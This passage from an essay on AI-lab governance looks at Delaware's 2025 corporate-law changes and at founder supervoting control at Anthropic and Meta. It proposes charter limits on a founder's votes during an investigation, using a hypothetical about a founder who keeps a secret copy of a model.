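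In March 2025 Delaware's legislature made such cases harder to bring. Controlling stockholders no longer owe damages for negligence, even gross negligence, so a plaintiff seeking money has to prove disloyalty or bad faith. The law also presumes that a listed company's directors are independent if the board has determined that they are under the stock exchange's rules, and a plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise. The 2003 challenge to Oracle's two Stanford professors would probably be harder to win today.

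The change most relevant to the engineer's case concerns deals between a company and its controlling stockholder. The surest way to protect such a deal from a lawsuit used to be approval by both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other stockholders. Now either is enough, except when the controlling stockholder is taking the company private. If the accused controls the lab's votes and, once the private copy is discovered, asks for a licence to keep it for "personal research", a friendly committee could approve the request. Stockholders would then have few grounds to sue if the committee's members were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith. But the licence wouldn't excuse a breach of SB 53.

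Supporters of the law argued that the courts had become unpredictable and that companies were leaving for other states, as SpaceX had. That is a fair worry for Delaware, but it was about mergers and pay, and nobody seems to have considered accusations by staff.

### The case for founder control

Anthropic wanted to insulate its founders from outside stockholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that their decisions may hurt the share price. For example, it says the company chose not to build image and video generators, which would sell, so it could use its computing power for research and safety. The company also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. An investor who planned to sell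 in six months might well have voted against both decisions.

This is a good argument, and many companies make some version of it. Nearly half of the American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg reports that Jay Ritter of the University of Florida found that since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed slightly. But founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the success.

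Relying on independent guardians instead also has drawbacks. Fortune (2026) describes how Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and left its social mission to a board that Unilever could not easily remove. The board's decisions led several American states to divest almost $1 billion from Unilever. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted", regardless of the damage. An AI lab's trustees could also be wrong, or accuse a good chief executive unjustly, so somebody should be able to overrule them.

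The defence of founder control is about who should decide when safety would cost money, so it doesn't give an accused founder a good claim to the final say over the accusation. The engineer is not an investor who wants faster profits, and a secret, unguarded copy of a model does nothing for the mission. If anything, she is protecting the mission from the founder. But founders can use their votes for any reason, and the majority that lets them reject a reckless product also lets them remove the directors who are examining the server logs.

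A company could close this gap and keep most of the protection. Anthropic's rules already require the Class F share to follow the public's votes when the founders can't agree. The same rule could apply while a founder is under investigation, but only to votes on removing the investigating directors or reversing their decision. At Meta, where one person holds the votes, the charter could say that Zuckerberg's extra votes don't count on those questions.

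Founders would object that anyone with a grudge could take away their votes by filling in a web form. To prevent this, the rule could apply only after independent directors, advised by an outside law firm, found the accusation credible, and the limit could expire after perhaps six months. A founder might still worry that hostile investors would use those months to take over the board. That risk is small at Anthropic, where the trust elects most of the board, and larger at Meta. The more serious obstacle is that a charter amendment needs a stockholder vote, so Zuckerberg would have to approve the limit on himself. Investors have much more leverage to ask for such a limit before a company goes public, and OpenAI, where no founder has voting control, is the only one of the five labs that has not yet gone public.
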